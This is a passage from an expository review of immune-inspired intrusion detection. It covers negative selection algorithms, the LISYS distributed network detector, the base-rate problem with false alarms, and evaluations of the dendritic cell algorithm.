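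They first consulted the 1994 formulas, which predicted that catching 80% of nonself would take 51 detectors and 21,953 candidates with r = 3, or 535 detectors but only 955 candidates with r = 4. When they ran the program with r = 4, however, it produced no detectors in a day. The formulas had greatly overestimated the work needed for Timid and now greatly underestimated it, so they are a poor guide to real data.

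Kim and Bentley raised r to 9. About one candidate in three now survived, though each detector still took about 72 seconds to make on their 400 MHz computer. They stopped at 1,000 detectors, which took 20 hours, and repeated the run five times.

| Test data | Flagged by 100 detectors | Flagged by 1,000 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Connections recorded during four kinds of attack | 9.5–11.1% | 14.1–15.9% |
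| Random strings | 0.48% | 2.28% |
| Normal connections not used in training | 7.89% | 12.63% |

The researchers estimated that catching 80% would take 643,775,165 detectors, which their computer would need 1,429 years to make. But their own formulas give about 71 million detectors and 158 years. Neither estimate is reliable, because the same formulas predict that 1,000 detectors would flag about 0.002% of random strings, and the detectors actually flagged roughly a thousand times as many.

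The table suggests a problem that faster computers would not solve. The detectors flagged attacks only slightly more often than normal connections, and adding detectors raised both rates. The false-alarm rate is rough because only 38 normal connections were tested, but Kim and Bentley also suspected that the normal and attack data contained overlapping patterns. They blamed the matching rule as well. Signs of an intrusion often involve a combination of fields, but r-contiguous matching only considers fields that are next to each other.

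Their test is good evidence against generating detectors at random for connection records this detailed. In their later design, detectors improve through mutation and selection, as B cells do, and negative selection only filters out detectors that match self.

### Faster generation, and no detectors at all

Stibor extended the argument about how much computation negative selection needs. A network of 254 computers that can each use 500 services on each of 254 outside servers has about 32 million possible connections. If all of them are normal, and the strings are 49 bits long with r = 12, then by the 1994 formula, finding one valid detector takes about 10^66,781 candidates. This is an extreme case, because real networks use only a small fraction of their possible connections, and those are not random, but it shows why generating candidates at random cannot work for a large self.

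D'haeseleer and colleagues had already found a way to avoid this for r-contiguous matching. A string is a valid detector if none of its r-bit pieces occurs at the same position in a self string. Starting from the end of the string, their program counts the valid ways to complete a detector from each possible piece. It can then build any valid detector directly.

In one example, self consists of 110100 and 100101, and r is 3. The counts show that 32 of the 64 possible strings are valid detectors. If these are sorted in numerical order and numbered from 0, detectors 14 to 19 begin with 011. To make detector 17, the program writes 011 and then uses the counts to choose each remaining bit, arriving at 011011. Every number from 0 to 31 leads to a valid detector, so the program discards no candidates. A slower version chooses detectors that overlap as little as possible. It needed 8% to 41% fewer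 detectors than the formula gives for random choice.

The time this method takes grows only in proportion to the number of self strings. The group used it to make five million detectors with r = 19 for a 3.2-megabyte program file. But the table of counts grows exponentially with r, and faster for larger alphabets. For Kim and Bentley's ten-valued fields and r = 9, the table would need about 24 billion entries. Stibor suspected that any method of generating all the detectors would take exponential time in r, but acknowledged that this was unproven.

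Later work avoided this difficulty. Elberfeld and Textor, in *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, showed how to build a compressed description of all valid detectors in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows as a fixed power of the input size instead of exponentially. In *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification* (2011), they then replaced the detectors with an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. The automaton classifies every string exactly as a complete set of detectors would.

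Building the automaton takes time proportional to the product of r, the alphabet size, the number of self strings and their length. For Kim and Bentley's data, that product is about 460,000. Each step takes several operations, but their computer could probably still have built the automaton in seconds or minutes. Classifying a string then takes time proportional to its length.

This removes the objection that r-contiguous matching takes too much computation, but it would not have fixed Kim and Bentley's detector. A complete set of detectors raises an alarm whenever any smaller set would, so with the same data and the same r it would have flagged at least as many normal connections.

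Positive selection, the opposite of negative selection, keeps the patterns that match self and treats a string as abnormal if it matches few of them. *Implementing Immune Repertoire Models Using Weighted Finite State Machines* (2023) shows that the two approaches are equivalent for common matching rules if each uses a complete set of patterns. Under these rules, every string matches the same total number of patterns, and each pattern either matches some self string or survives screening. A string that matches more patterns of one kind must therefore match fewer of the other. A single computer that can hold the complete set gains no accuracy by using negative instead of positive selection. Any advantage has to come from incomplete sets, such as those created by dividing detectors among machines.

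### Detectors for numerical data

Other researchers tried to reduce the computation required by replacing strings with points and spheres. Each observation is a point whose coordinates are measurements between 0 and 1, and each detector is a sphere. In Ji and Dasgupta's version, the program picks a random point outside the existing detectors and expands a sphere around it until the sphere reaches the nearest normal example. The program stops adding spheres when it estimates that they cover enough of the space.

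Negative selection works reasonably well when each example has only a few measurements. Ji and Dasgupta tested it on a standard dataset of iris flowers with four measurements each, using half the flowers of one species as self. Depending on the species, the detectors caught between 88% and nearly 100% of the other flowers and wrongly flagged between 1% and 13% of the normal ones. Stibor later tested a one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical method that learns a boundary around normal examples, on the same flowers. In its best configuration, the support vector machine did about equally well.

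The results were very different when Stibor tried both methods on network connections with 41 measurements each. The spheres caught at most 2.66% of attacks on average, while the support vector machine caught about 99.8%. Stibor tested on the same normal connections that were used for training, so the false-alarm rates mean little, but this doesn't explain why the spheres missed so many attacks. (The data set has other flaws too.)

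The program had stopped after making only one or two spheres because it estimated that they covered 99% of the space. Stibor blames the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, which can have a very large volume and still leave many corners of the space uncovered. Another likely reason is that the normal connections occupied one small part of the space. Random test points would nearly always land far from them, so one huge sphere could pass the coverage test and still miss attacks that resembled normal traffic.

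### Is negative selection suited to anomaly detection?

Stibor began a doctorate hoping to build an intrusion detector with negative selection, but ended it convinced that the method was unsuitable for anomaly detection in general. One complaint was that researchers compared new versions of the algorithm only with old ones, never with established statistical methods. Researchers have continued to use negative selection. *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the last decade* (2021) lists work on credit card fraud, email spam and faults in hydroelectric generators.

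*A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data* (Textor, 2012) is the best reply to Stibor. It used the efficient algorithms to compare string-based negative selection with several established techniques on 14 real-world data sets, and negative selection performed slightly better on average than any of them. Textor had helped invent the algorithms, but the study tested the string method more broadly than Stibor had, and its results make the general verdict against negative selection hard to defend.

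The 1994 method gives only a yes-or-no result, but Textor's implementation can also count how many detectors match a string instead of raising an alarm at the first match. Textor points out in *Negative Selection Algorithms* that the count serves as an anomaly score, so users can choose the score that triggers an alarm.

Both sets of results make sense if the matching rule has to suit the data. Textor's data were sequences, in which neighbouring symbols often belong together. A network record joins separate fields, such as addresses and port numbers, in an order somebody chose. Stibor's experiment with points on a square suggests that r should be at least as long as the piece of information it has to capture. If a record contains both short and long fields, a value of r that suits one may be wrong for another. Faster algorithms don't solve this problem, and it seems to be the most durable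 of Stibor's objections.

T cells do not encounter every body protein during screening in the thymus. In *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?*, Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues (2020) therefore simulated screening with an incomplete sample of self, using both English text and protein fragments. The surviving detectors could still separate self from foreign strings, including strings they had not encountered, but only if each detector was moderately general and the two kinds of string were different enough. The task was harder with protein fragments because those from the body and from microbes are often similar. Screening with a well-chosen sample of self instead of a random one greatly improved the results.

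## Spreading detection across many machines

The best remaining argument for negative selection is that it lets many machines share the work of detection without communicating. LISYS, Hofmeyr and Forrest's network detector, is the fullest attempt to use it this way. Each computer on a local network holds its own small set of detectors and compares every new connection on the network with them. This works only on a broadcast network, where every computer receives every packet, including those addressed to other computers.

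LISYS reads only the packets that open a connection. It records which two computers are involved and which service they are using, such as email or remote login, in 49 bits: eight for the computer on the local network, 32 for the other computer, one to show which of the two is the server, and eight for the service. A detector is also a 49-bit string, and LISYS uses r-contiguous matching with r set to 12.

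### The life of a detector

LISYS creates each detector as 49 random bits and compares it with live traffic for its first four days. If the detector matches anything even once during that time, LISYS deletes it and makes a new one. This is negative selection without a stored collection of normal data, so no central machine has to make detectors for the others. As with any training on live traffic, an attack that continues throughout the four days will count as normal.

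Generating detectors at random failed for Kim and Bentley but took little computation in LISYS. Hofmeyr (1999), in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*, found that normal connections were so similar to one another that, at one setting, it took about four attempts to generate a valid detector. It would have taken about 6,200 if the self set had been the same number of random strings. Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman, in *Revisiting LISYS*, attribute Kim and Bentley's failure to their ten-valued encoding, under which a detector with r = 4 matches roughly 100,000 times as many strings as one with r = 9, and Kim and Bentley tried no values in between.

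A detector that survives its trial is mature and can raise an alarm, but only after ten matches. Its count of matches falls by about one a day, so a few matches with harmless new connections usually don't raise an alarm. Like the system-call monitor's requirement for clustered mismatches, this rule can miss an attacker who works slowly.

After ten matches, a detector activates and LISYS messages a human operator, who has a day to reply. This is how LISYS implements costimulation. If the operator confirms the attack, the detector can become a memory detector. If no reply comes, LISYS deletes the detector and puts a new random one on trial. The operator can therefore remove detectors that cause false alarms by not replying.

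Hofmeyr considered the opposite rule, under which the operator would have to order the deletion of each faulty detector. He rejected it partly because an intruder in the operator's position could then delete every detector. But the rule he chose also has a weakness, because LISYS treats an unanswered alarm as a false one. If the operator is on holiday, or an intruder blocks the replies, LISYS will delete the detectors that caught the attack.

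If several detectors on one machine respond to the same connection, the one with the closest match becomes a memory detector. It needs only one match to raise an alarm, and it has no fixed lifespan. LISYS limits memory detectors to a set share of all detectors. When they reach this limit, the one that has gone longest without being useful becomes an ordinary detector again.

Other mature detectors face a small random chance of deletion at every step and last 14 days on average. As in the body, this turnover keeps moving the gaps in coverage. The drawback is that some detectors are always still being tested and can't detect anything yet, about 23% of them at any moment in Hofmeyr and Forrest's main test.

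### Sensitivity levels and scrambled bits

The ten-match rule works badly when an attack comes from many addresses at once, because each connection may match a different detector and no detector reaches ten. Each machine therefore has a sensitivity level, which rises by one whenever one of its detectors goes from zero matches to one. Each rise lowers the number of matches that every detector on that machine needs by one. After three rises, for example, seven matches are enough. The level falls by about one every two and a half hours.

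Each machine also puts the bits of a connection in its own order before comparing them with its detectors, so that the machines do not all have the same holes. In Hofmeyr and Forrest's example, which uses eight-bit strings and r = 3, one machine keeps the original order and another uses the order 1-6-2-5-8-3-7-4.

| Order of bits | First string | Second string | Longest run of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
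| Original | 01101011 | 00010011 | Three positions, so they match |
| Rearranged | 00111110 | 00001011 | Two positions, so they do not match |

Suppose the first string is normal and the second belongs to an attack. On the first machine, any detector that matches the attack through its last three bits also matches the normal string and fails its trial. On the second machine the two strings have less in common, so more possible detectors match only the attack.

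Simply rearranging the bits did worse than leaving them alone when Hofmeyr tested it on attack connections that closely resembled normal ones. The main experiments therefore used a stronger scrambling, which divides the string into six bytes, replaces each byte with another value from a random table, and then shuffles the bytes.

### Hofmeyr and Forrest's simulation

Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days on a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. They removed the traffic to web servers and FTP (file transfer) servers, because new computers contact these all the time and their connections have no stable normal pattern. According to Hofmeyr's thesis, the filtering also removed computers whose addresses kept changing and one machine that an administrator used to scan the others at random. This left 1.5 million connections, which contained only 3,900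 distinct normal strings.

The recording also contained seven real incidents. In most of them, an outsider probed the network for services with known weaknesses. In another, intruders took over an internal computer and used it to probe about 4,500 computers elsewhere.

The test ran offline on a single computer, which simulated all 50 machines with 100 detectors each. It generated normal traffic by drawing connections at random from the recording, in proportion to how often each had occurred. After 30 simulated days, Hofmeyr and Forrest replayed the seven incidents with a day of normal traffic between them. Over 30 runs, LISYS detected all seven incidents and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. In each incident it flagged at least 44% of the abnormal connections.

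They also measured what each mechanism contributed.

| Mechanism | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Requiring ten matches instead of one | Cut false alarms almost tenfold |
| Trial period | Shortening it from 4 days to half a day raised false alarms from 1.7 to 15 a day |
| Confirmation by an operator | Cut false alarms threefold |
| Sensitivity levels | Detected up to ten times as many connections in a simulated attack from many addresses |
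| Different scrambling on each machine | Detected up to three times as many abnormal connections that resembled normal ones |
| Memory detectors | Raised detection of repeated connections from 25% to 75% |

Confirmation seems to cut false alarms threefold only if the operator is very attentive. In Hofmeyr's experiments, which simulated an operator who never made a mistake, false alarms fell from 7.8 to 2.6 a day when the operator replied within about six minutes. With a delay of a day they fell only to 4.3, because a faulty detector can keep raising alarms until LISYS deletes it.

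To test memory, Hofmeyr and Forrest used 1,000 random new connections between internal computers, which Hofmeyr suggests can represent a worm spreading inside the network. LISYS detected 25% of them the first time and 75% when the same connections came back 20 days later. When ordinary detectors lived indefinitely, the second response was no better than the first, so the improvement required a supply of new detectors as well as memory detectors.

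A real worm would be harder to recognise from memory, because a memory detector records which computers connected and which service they used, but nothing about the worm's code. Every newly infected machine is a new source of connections, and an old memory detector will match them only if it happens to match the new address too. This seems to me a more serious limit on defending against self-replicating software than the 25% figure.

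LISYS adapted slowly when the network changed. Hofmeyr trained detectors on one week of traffic and then exposed them to the full range of connections from the 50 days. False alarms started at about 3,000 a day, then fell to 50 after a week and 10 after three weeks.

### Retests on smaller networks

Balthrop and colleagues first repeated the work on two weeks of traffic from six computers behind a single gateway. They used a simplified LISYS, with 6,000 detectors on one machine and no sensitivity levels, scrambling, memory or operator. They then attacked the network with a free security scanner. LISYS detected four of the eight attacks: a denial-of-service attack, an attack on an FTP server and two conspicuous port scans. It missed a stealthier scan. An informal survey suggested that even a perfect detector that read only opening packets would catch at most about 40% of common kinds of attack.

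In *Computation in the Wild*, Forrest, Balthrop and colleagues (2002) tested scrambling on the same traffic. They made 100 sets of 5,000 detectors and gave each set its own random order of bits. The test data contained 396 attack strings and 26 normal strings that had not occurred in training. With the bits in their original order, the detectors flagged 334 of the attack strings and 17 of the normal ones. Together, the rearranged sets flagged every string in both groups.

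A plain list of the connections in the training data would have given exactly the same result. Combining many views had closed the holes, but LISYS could no longer accept new connections that resembled familiar ones. The individual rearrangements varied widely, and almost all did better than the original order, so Forrest and colleagues thought that choosing the ones with few false alarms would work much better than using them all.

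In *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003) tested the complete system on 62 days of traffic from a network with 17 active machines. They removed less of the irregular traffic than Hofmeyr and Forrest had, and they kept the connections in their original order. Hofmeyr and Forrest had drawn connections at random, which spread harmless new ones evenly over time. In real traffic, harmless new connections can come in bursts, and a burst can push a detector over its threshold just as an attack does.

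They raised the threshold from 10 matches to 100 and lengthened the trial from 4 days to 20. They chose these values after three runs on data that included attacks, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. Over 120 runs, LISYS raised 4.1 false alarms a day and flagged 61.4% of attack packets on average, though results were uneven across individual attacks.

| Attack | Attack packets | Runs in which LISYS flagged at least one |
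|---|---|---|
| On the firewall | 12 | 1 of 120 |
| Probe for little-used services | 27 | 99 of 120 |
| Probe of SSH, a remote login service | 56 | 83 of 120 |
| Denial of service | 284 | 119 of 120 |
| On an FTP server | 576 | 109 of 120 |

The failure on the firewall attack isn't surprising, because twelve packets cannot bring a detector to its threshold of 100 matches unless its count was already high or the sensitivity level had greatly lowered that threshold.

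To find out how much of LISYS's complexity was necessary, Glickman and colleagues compared it with a very simple program that stored the 860 distinct packets from the first 30 days and flagged anything else. The program caught 97.7% of attack packets but raised 101.7 false alarms a day. After they added approximate matching and confirmation by an operator, it raised around 20 false alarms a day and still caught between 80% and 98% of attack packets. They considered this version better than LISYS for anyone who could tolerate that many false alarms.

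Much of LISYS's performance therefore came from mechanisms that work just as well with a list of normal connections. Negative selection may still have helped. When the researchers gave the simple program a match threshold too, and reduced LISYS to a fixed set of detectors with one scrambling, LISYS still did slightly better. They suspected this was because each detector keeps its own count, which makes a burst of similar connections more likely to raise an alarm than a burst of unrelated ones. They were unsure whether the advantage would carry over to other data.

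Glickman and colleagues also removed memory detectors from the full system, which made no significant difference. But the attacks came only a day apart, so ordinary detectors still had high counts from the previous attack and memory detectors could add little. Giving every machine the same scrambling made no significant difference to average performance either, although false alarms varied more from run to run. Hofmeyr and Forrest had measured a large benefit from scrambling each machine differently, but for attacks that closely resemble normal traffic, and the attacks in this test may not have resembled it closely enough.

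### What machines lose by working alone

Hofmeyr acknowledged that these experiments only simulated running LISYS across separate machines, and that a later live version was not distributed. Still, the simulation gives some support to the claim that such a system would survive losing a few computers. Almost every machine's detectors contributed to overall detection, and no machine was much more useful than the rest. Losing one would mean missing slightly more attacks, whereas losing part of a shared list of normal connections would cause false alarms.

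The disadvantage is that no machine can correct another's mistake. LISYS raises an alarm whenever any machine does, so an extra machine can catch attacks that the others miss but can also add false alarms. Hofmeyr showed that, in general, if a system raises any false alarms, adding machines eventually produces more false alarms unless the machines communicate. Independence also slows learning. In Hofmeyr and Forrest's design, memory detectors copy themselves to neighbouring machines, but LISYS did not include this, so its machines did not share what they learned about an attack.

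Working alone became a bigger problem as broadcast networks were replaced by switched ones, which deliver each packet only to the computer it is addressed to. In the original simulation, 5,000 detectors checked each connection. On a switched network, only the computers at either end could check it, and together they had at most 200 detectors. Adding detectors would be an easy remedy, since 5,000 take up only about 31 kilobytes.

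Replacing the view of the whole network would be harder. In one of the seven original incidents, an outsider tried a single service on 30 computers, and the whole incident consisted of 36 opening packets. Every machine on a broadcast network could count all 36, but on a switched network each of the 30 would have received only one or two, far short of ten matches. A worm that tries each machine only once or twice would escape detection for the same reason.

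Glickman and colleagues suggested that machines could send each other copies of their opening packets, perhaps over a separate network that would act a little like the body's lymph system. LISYS could also run inside the switch, but then an intruder who disabled the switch's detector would disable all detection. The simplest choice was to let each machine monitor only its own traffic. That would keep the machines independent and might make their detectors more varied, but it would not reveal a probe spread thinly across 30 computers.

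## Keeping false alarms few enough to act on

In Hofmeyr and Forrest's simulation, LISYS raised 1.76 false alarms a day on a network that opened about 25,000 connections a day, or about one for every 14,000 connections. Even at that low rate, only about 12% of alarms would be real if one connection in 100,000 were hostile and LISYS caught every one. The network would get one real alarm and about seven false ones every four days.

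One person can easily check two alarms a day, but a security company watching 10,000 such networks would get 2,500 real alarms and 17,600 false ones every day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 420 analysts. Better detection could not help, because LISYS already catches everything in this example. For half of the alarms to be real, LISYS would have to raise only a seventh as many false ones.

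### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore how rare a condition is when they interpret a test for it. Suppose a medical test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people for the test to get wrong. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the probability that an alarm is real is

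P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)].

P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|not I) is the false-alarm rate. Nearly all activity is harmless, so P(not I) is close to 1, and even a small false-alarm rate can make the last term much larger than the others.

In Axelsson's example, a site with a few dozen workstations records a million log entries a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in about ten entries. If a detector examines the entries in groups of ten, it has to find the two groups out of 100,000 that come from intrusions.

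| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real, if it catches every intrusion | The same, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. The statistical anomaly detectors in his review had rates at least ten times higher. Two methods that learned from Unix system calls came close to the target, as did the best signature-based product in a US military test, but he was unsure whether these results would hold elsewhere.

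Even the first row may be too optimistic about how people react to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. He also cites old advice to burglars to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

These figures are assumptions, and the base rate can change quickly. A worm that has infected one machine may open thousands of hostile connections in an hour, so an alarm is much more likely to be real during an outbreak, but by then the worm is already spreading.

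A defense can also require a second sign of attack before it raises an alarm. Suppose this sign accompanies every attack but only one in ten of the harmless events that set off LISYS. Requiring both would cut false alarms from 1.76 to 0.18 a day and raise the share of alarms that are real from 12% to 59%. This works only if the harmless events that set off LISYS mostly don't trigger the second sign. A large download that triggers both would still cause a false alarm.

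LISYS got its second signal from a human operator, so each false alarm took up that person's time. Researchers at the University of Nottingham and elsewhere looked to immunology for a signal that a computer could produce by itself.

### Responding to damage

In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that the immune system reacts to damage rather than foreignness. Her danger theory was controversial, but it addressed facts that are hard to explain if foreignness is the trigger. The immune system leaves alone the millions of foreign bacteria in the intestines, yet it attacks the body's own tissue in diseases such as multiple sclerosis.

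According to *Detecting Danger* (Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer, 2010), the important difference in the theory is how cells die. A cell that dies from injury or infection breaks up chaotically and releases substances that act as danger signals. Cells also die in an orderly way as part of normal maintenance, and the substances they release then suppress an immune response.

Dendritic cells detect both danger signals and safe signals. They also collect protein fragments from the surrounding tissue, then travel to a lymph node and present the fragments to T cells. If a dendritic cell has detected mostly danger signals, the T cells learn to attack whatever carries those fragments; if it has detected mostly safe signals, they learn to tolerate it. The dendritic cell classifies the fragments by the conditions in which it found them, not by their structure.

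Danger theory partly answers Kephart's objection that computer users keep installing new programs, because a defense built on it could leave an unfamiliar program alone until something started to go wrong.

In 2003, Aickelin and others outlined a project to build an intrusion detection system that used danger signals. They planned to collect signals from individual computers and the network, and compare them with the alerts of ordinary intrusion detectors. They would treat an alert that coincided with signs of damage as the equivalent of a violent cell death, and one that did not as normal. They hoped this would reduce false alarms and avoid the scaling problems of negative selection. In *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*, Aickelin, Greensmith and Twycross (2004) acknowledged that the plan did not yet specify an algorithm or settle where the danger signals would come from.

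### The dendritic cell algorithm

This project's algorithm takes in two streams of data. One contains suspects, such as the identification number of a running program, which enters the stream each time the program makes a system call. The other contains measurements of the whole machine's condition, which a person sorts into four categories in advance. Greensmith and colleagues give examples for a computer that may be scanning a network for targets.

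| Category | In the body | On the computer |
|---|---|---|
| PAMP, a strong sign of attack | Molecules that microbes make and the body does not | Network error messages per second |
| Danger | Remains of cells that died from damage | Packets sent per second |
| Safe | Substances from orderly cell death | Packets larger than expected, since scans send small ones |
| Inflammation, which amplifies the others | Heat and swelling | No user at the machine |

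A population of artificial cells, typically 100, samples both streams. At each update, every cell adds to three running totals, each a weighted sum of the signals. The "mature" total measures evidence of an attack. If a PAMP has a weight of 2, danger has a weight of 1 and safe has a weight of −3, so evidence that all is well can cancel evidence of trouble. The "semi-mature" total counts only safe signals. The remaining total adds up all the signals and works as a timer. (Its name in the algorithm is costimulation, but it doesn't confirm anything.)

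When the timer passes a cell's threshold, the cell stops collecting. If its mature total is larger than its semi-mature total, it becomes mature and gives every suspect it has collected a label of 1. Otherwise it becomes semi-mature and gives them a label of 0. A new cell then takes its place. Thresholds vary randomly within 50% of a middle value, so the cells average the signals over different lengths of time.

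A program's final anomaly score is the average of its labels. A score near 1 means the program was usually active when the machine showed signs of trouble. Greensmith and colleagues compare this to guilt by association.

The original dendritic cell algorithm had more than ten parameters and many random steps, which made it hard to analyse. *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (Greensmith and Aickelin, 2010) therefore introduced a simpler version with only a danger signal D and a safe signal S. At each update, every cell's timer advances by D + S and its context total k changes by D − 2S. A cell that finishes with a positive k is mature.

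Suppose a text editor is running when someone starts a network scanner. Two cells, one with a lifespan of 50 and the other 100, take turns collecting system calls, so each gets half of every program's calls.

| Second | D | S | Timer (D + S) | Change in k (D − 2S) | System calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 50 | −70 | Editor 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 50 | −70 | Editor 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 50 | +20 | Editor 2, scanner 2 |
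| 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | +50 | Scanner 2 |

The short-lived cell finishes every second, with totals of −70, −70, 20 and 50. The long-lived cell finishes after seconds 2 and 4, with totals of −140 and 70. All four of the scanner's calls end up in cells with positive totals, so its score is 1. The editor is harmless but scores 0.33, because it was still running when the scan began and two of its six calls ended up in cells with positive totals.

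This score treats a total of −1 the same as a total of −200. Greensmith and Aickelin also tried dividing the sum of the cells' totals by the number of calls, which gives 35 for the scanner and about −32 for the editor. They found this measure worked better for borderline programs.

The algorithm needs little computation. According to *Theoretical formulation and analysis of the deterministic dendritic cell algorithm* (2013), the number of timer updates equals the number of signal readings times the number of cells.

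### Tests on a port scan and a file server

Greensmith and Aickelin tested the simpler version on a recording of a remote session in which someone ran the scanning program nmap. The recording contained about 25,000 system calls and 38 pairs of signal readings. Nmap scored 0.97 and the process that launched it 0.83, while the command shell scored 0.62 and the remote-login program 0.20. A threshold of 0.69, calculated from the signals in the same recording, separated the attack from normal activity. The original version gave the shell 0.71, which would have been a false alarm. A single recording with four programs of interest is very weak evidence of how often that would happen in ordinary use.

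Twycross, Aickelin and Whitbrook ran a harder test in *Detecting Anomalous Process Behaviour using Second Generation Artificial Immune Systems*. They reproduced 55 different sessions from a real FTP server and recorded attacks on a vulnerable copy of the server software. From these they built 40 scenarios of about 50 minutes each. Half contained a successful attack, and the rest contained normal sessions, either alone or with one failed attack.

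The tlr algorithm combines dendritic cells with negative selection. Its artificial T cells respond only to system calls that did not occur in training. Its dendritic cells mature only when they encounter a level of memory use or a number of open files that did not occur in training. tlr raises an alarm only when both happen within the same short period. If an unfamiliar call appears while memory use and the number of open files look normal, tlr deletes the T cells that match the call.

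| Method | Attack scenarios flagged | Normal scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of system calls seen in training | 90% | 60% |
| Negative selection on system calls | 90% | 60% |
| Memory and file signals alone | 100% | 100% |
| tlr, memory signal only | 70% | 20% |
| tlr, memory and one file signal | 60% | 20% |
| tlr, memory and two file signals | 75% | 15% |
| Dendritic cell algorithm | 100% | 83% |

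This is good evidence for requiring two signals. System calls and resource use were each poor at distinguishing normal scenarios from attacks, but combining them cut false alarms to a quarter of the number from system calls alone. The tradeoff was that tlr missed five of the 20 attacks. The differences between its three versions are probably too small to mean much, since one scenario accounts for five percentage points.

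The test also favoured tlr because Twycross and colleagues chose three of their 14 measurements after seeing how the measurements varied in both normal sessions and attacks. Somebody preparing for an unknown attack could not do that. The 15% false-alarm rate is still high. A server that ran such scenarios all day would produce about four false alarms, although the true number might be lower because real sessions are more repetitive and further apart.

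The dendritic cell algorithm flagged nearly everything. Twycross and colleagues took its results from Greensmith's doctoral thesis, which used the same recordings. They point out that the algorithm needs many more system calls to work well, and that it is designed to tell individual processes apart, but the recordings did not identify them.

### A test on worms

Shafiq, Khayam and Farooq (2008), in *Improving Accuracy of Immune-inspired Malware Detectors by using Intelligent Features*, tested the algorithm on self-replicating software. They logged the network sessions of 13 home, office and university computers over 12 months. They then infected virtual machines with real worms such as Blaster and MyDoom, and simulated three more. They inserted each worm's traffic, usually 15 minutes of it, into every computer's log at a random time.

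At first, the dendritic cell algorithm used ordinary signals, such as packets per second and the variety of addresses contacted. With these signals, it caught about 62% of the malicious activity. Its false-alarm rate was between 1% and 3% on most computers but 23% and 26% on two home computers, where file sharing and multimedia programs produced heavy, irregular traffic.

Shafiq and colleagues then designed better measurements over 30-second periods, including how bursty the connections were, how widely their destinations were spread, and how far the ports in use differed from the computer's usual pattern. The table gives averages over the 13 computers.

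| Method | Ordinary signals: caught | Ordinary signals: false-alarm rate | Better signals: caught | Better signals: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative selection | 54% | 8% | 95% | 0.3% |
| Dendritic cell algorithm | 62% | 6% | 95% | About 0.05% |
| Support vector machine | Not tested | Not tested | 99% | About 0.04% |

The choice of signals mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With the better signals, negative selection and the dendritic cell algorithm had almost the same detection rate, and the support vector machine did better than both. Shafiq and colleagues thought the support vector machine needed too much computation for practical use, but they were judging by the computers of 2008.

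Axelsson's argument applies to these numbers too. If the detector makes one decision every 30 seconds, it makes 2,880 a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% then produces more than one false alarm a day per computer, or over 1,000 a day in a company with 1,000 computers. Most of those computers would probably go months without being infected by a worm.

### Is it only a linear classifier?

Critics argue that the dendritic cell algorithm does no more than a linear classifier, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In the simplified formula, a cell matures when its total danger signal exceeds twice its total safe signal, so the boundary is a straight line on a graph of danger against safety.

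Linear rules cannot represent some simple patterns. Suppose attacks combine high memory use with few open files, or low memory use with many, while in normal activity both are high or both are low. No straight line separates attacks from normal activity.

Greensmith and colleagues reply that their algorithm is closer to a filter and "is not a classification algorithm". It is meant to connect a change in the machine's condition with the program that may have caused it, even if the data about each arrive at different times. This fairly describes what the cells add to the formula. With a linear rule applied to each second's signals, an operator could see that something was wrong in seconds 3 and 4 of the example, but not that the scanner was a more likely cause than the editor. Still, averaging over several time periods and counting which programs were active is fairly simple, and the tests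 above do not establish that doing it with a population of cells works better than doing it directly.

The other complaint is that, because the algorithm has no training phase, someone must decide by hand which measurements indicate danger, which indicate safety, and how much each should count. Greensmith and colleagues based the relative weights on laboratory experiments with dendritic cells. They say these weights worked well in their applications but are not fundamental to the algorithm, and users may change them. But there is no obvious reason why weights from human cells should suit network packets, and Shafiq and colleagues complained that the algorithm's creators had offered no systematic way to choose them.

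Greensmith and Aickelin concede that the original parameter settings were "somewhat arbitrary" and that it was still unclear which parts of the algorithm were responsible for its performance, so they built a version with only three parameters.

One solution is to learn the weights from data. Shafiq and colleagues tuned theirs on labelled traffic, and it then no longer mattered which measurement went into which category. *Quiet in Class* (2013) goes further and replaces the algorithm's linear classification stage with a linear support vector machine, which learns its weights from data. Both approaches lose an advantage of the original algorithm, which did not need anyone to collect and label examples of attacks first.

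### Damage that appears in time

Most of the signals in these tests, such as a high packet rate or an unfamiliar level of memory use, show only that a computer is doing something unusual, not that it is being damaged. They are poor second signals because harmless but unusual activity can trigger both halves of the test, as file sharing probably did on the two home computers.

Crashed programs, corrupted files and services that stop responding would be more independent evidence, but they appear later. The body can survive losing a few cells before it responds, but the owner of a single computer may not be able to replace the files whose destruction raises the alarm. In a large network, damage to the first few infected machines can serve as a warning if it reaches the others quickly enough. An intruder who only copies data does no such damage, so these signs would not reveal the intrusion.

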